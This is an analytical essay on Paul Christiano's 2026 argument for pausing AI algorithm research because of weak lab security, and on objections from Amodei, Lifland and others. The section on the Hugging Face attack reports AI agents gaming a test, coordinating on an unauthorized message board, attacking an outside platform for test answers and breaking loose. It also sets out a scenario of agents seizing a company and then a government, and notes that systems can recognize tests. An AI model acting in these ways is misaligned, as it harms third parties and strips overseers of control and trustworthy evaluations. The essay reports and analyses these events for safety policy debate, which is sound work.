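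The evidence for the first step is strong. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, makes much the same argument and points to a July break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup. If a startup can get in, a government's hackers probably can too. The third step is less certain because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer AI researchers, even with stolen algorithms, so theft might shrink an American lead without eliminating it.

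The proposal follows nearly the same principle as a scaling policy: developers should stop when their protections are inadequate and resume when the protections improve. In 2023 he thought companies could defensibly continue, and he expected tests for dangerous abilities to trigger a pause at some future point. In 2026 he thinks companies should already pause because their security is poor.

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what position anyone held.

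Milder forms of slowing down had more support by then. In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*). Its chief scientist argued for slower AI research in early September (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*). Days later Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for a slowdown (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Yet public support from company leaders had evidently not yet had much effect at Anthropic, which by METR's estimate was still moving at its doubled pace in October.

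### Objections to pausing

Amodei rejected a full pause in an essay of 30 November, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

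Christiano's security argument answers the first of these reasons. Racing ahead does not preserve a company's lead if a rival can copy its results, so the case for racing depends on security that he thinks the companies lack. A better reply, that companies can repair their security while research continues, may hold if superintelligence is five years away. But if there is a one-in-three chance of it within a year, repairs that take six to 12 months could easily come too late.

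Amodei's alternative is for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the longer wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff. Both delays are shorter than the time Christiano thinks security repairs need.

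Lifland objects to Amodei from the other side, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If he is right, Christiano's pause would also be too short to solve alignment, but its purpose is to make a later slowdown possible.

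Erdil, who thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely than Christiano does, told Patel it is too early to pause. If he is right about the odds, a pause now would probably use up months when little was at stake. In the episode's subtitle, Patel quotes another objection, that if companies pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake".

Waiting might have other advantages, and *AI pause*, an essay in favour of stopping as soon as possible, describes some of them before disputing them. More advanced AI would be more useful for safety research during the pause. Political support may last for only one pause, which would be wasted if it came too early. The public might also turn against AI safety if nothing bad seemed imminent. The essay replies that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time. On Christiano's argument, every algorithm a rival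 steals in the meantime also makes stopping harder.

Christiano's pause on algorithms would also leave companies free to build more data centres, so they would resume with more computing power and might quickly make up lost ground. Holden Karnofsky raised a similar concern in *We're not ready* (October 2023), warning that calls for a pause might produce only a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that let algorithms and hardware keep improving. Christiano's pause would be hard to police too, because a few researchers can test an idea in a small experiment that outsiders would never notice. Over six to 12 months, though, the extra hardware would probably be a modest problem compared with a stolen superintelligence.

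Some people fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would forget about such a valuable technology for an extremely long time. The objection is weaker against Christiano's proposal than against a general ban, because under his proposal companies could keep selling their existing models.

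### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents used the board to try to cheat on a test, and around 700 joined the attack to get the test answers.

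OpenAI at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company considers the attack the most severe case of its kind it has found among its models.

Christiano uses the incident as a model of a larger takeover. In Häggström's summary of the podcast, a group of agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The July episode he described on CNN was probably part of the same events.

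The incident also gives some idea of how quickly people notice such things. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May, more than a month before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. In a six-month intelligence explosion, a delay that long could take up a fifth or more of the process, and the systems would keep improving during it.

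In 2022, Christiano warned that there might be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI. He thought there would probably be no strong consensus that catastrophically risky systems could arrive soon until such systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. Even if people did agree, he saw a good chance that they would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge, and Covid lowered his confidence.

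This can be consistent with his October 2023 view that signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe, because evidence can appear long before people agree on what it means. The summer of 2026 fits both views fairly well. The attack was a clear sign, and people reacted. Members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*), and OpenAI cited the attack when it said it would slow down. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the attack as the event that ended researchers' optimism about alignment.

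However, the alarm came late. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, note that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, that the company disclosed only part of this, at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse it had been. By September Christiano put the risk of losing control within a year at 4%, which is surely meaningful. People still disagreed about whether to pause. Christiano's 2022 forecast has held up well.

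His 2023 case for scaling policies has done less well. The warning came before any catastrophe, as he expected, but companies have neither clearly managed the danger nor paused. The policies also rely on tests, and in 2023 he thought the standards needed to flag more than 90% of unsafe systems. That is harder if AI systems can recognize a test, as he warned in Toronto.

### How much this could add to the risk

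Christiano's estimates imply that the risk of takeover once superintelligence exists, allowing for the precautions people are likely to take, may have risen from about 22% in 2023 to about 30% in September 2026. The rise is small enough to be noise. If it is real, he has probably become less confident in people's efforts to prevent a takeover, rather than more afraid of what AI would do without them.

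In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at around 85% without any effort to prevent it, so efforts had to remove about 74% of that risk to bring it down to 22%. If he now expects them to remove only 65% of the same risk, the chance rises to 30%. Raising the 85% figure would make less difference because it was already so high. Even if takeover were certain without any effort, removing 74% of the risk would leave a 26% chance.

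These efforts include both alignment research and slowing down, and the calculation can't separate the two. His statements point more towards slowing down. His view of existing alignment methods has changed little since 2022, while weak security and institutions that may miss the warning signs are prominent new parts of his case. Short timelines also contribute, because they leave less time for research, fixing security and reaching agreements between countries.

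The full-speed condition already assumes that people don't slow down, so doubts about whether they will can't explain a higher estimate under that condition. If Christiano's coin flip reflects greater pessimism about controlling superintelligence, he must be more worried about alignment itself or about a takeoff too fast for people to correct their mistakes. His statements about alignment only weakly support the first explanation.

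None of these points can replace timelines as the explanation for the higher near-term risk. If Christiano still gave only a 15% chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030, his September estimate of a 15% risk of takeover by that date would require takeover to be certain once such AI existed.
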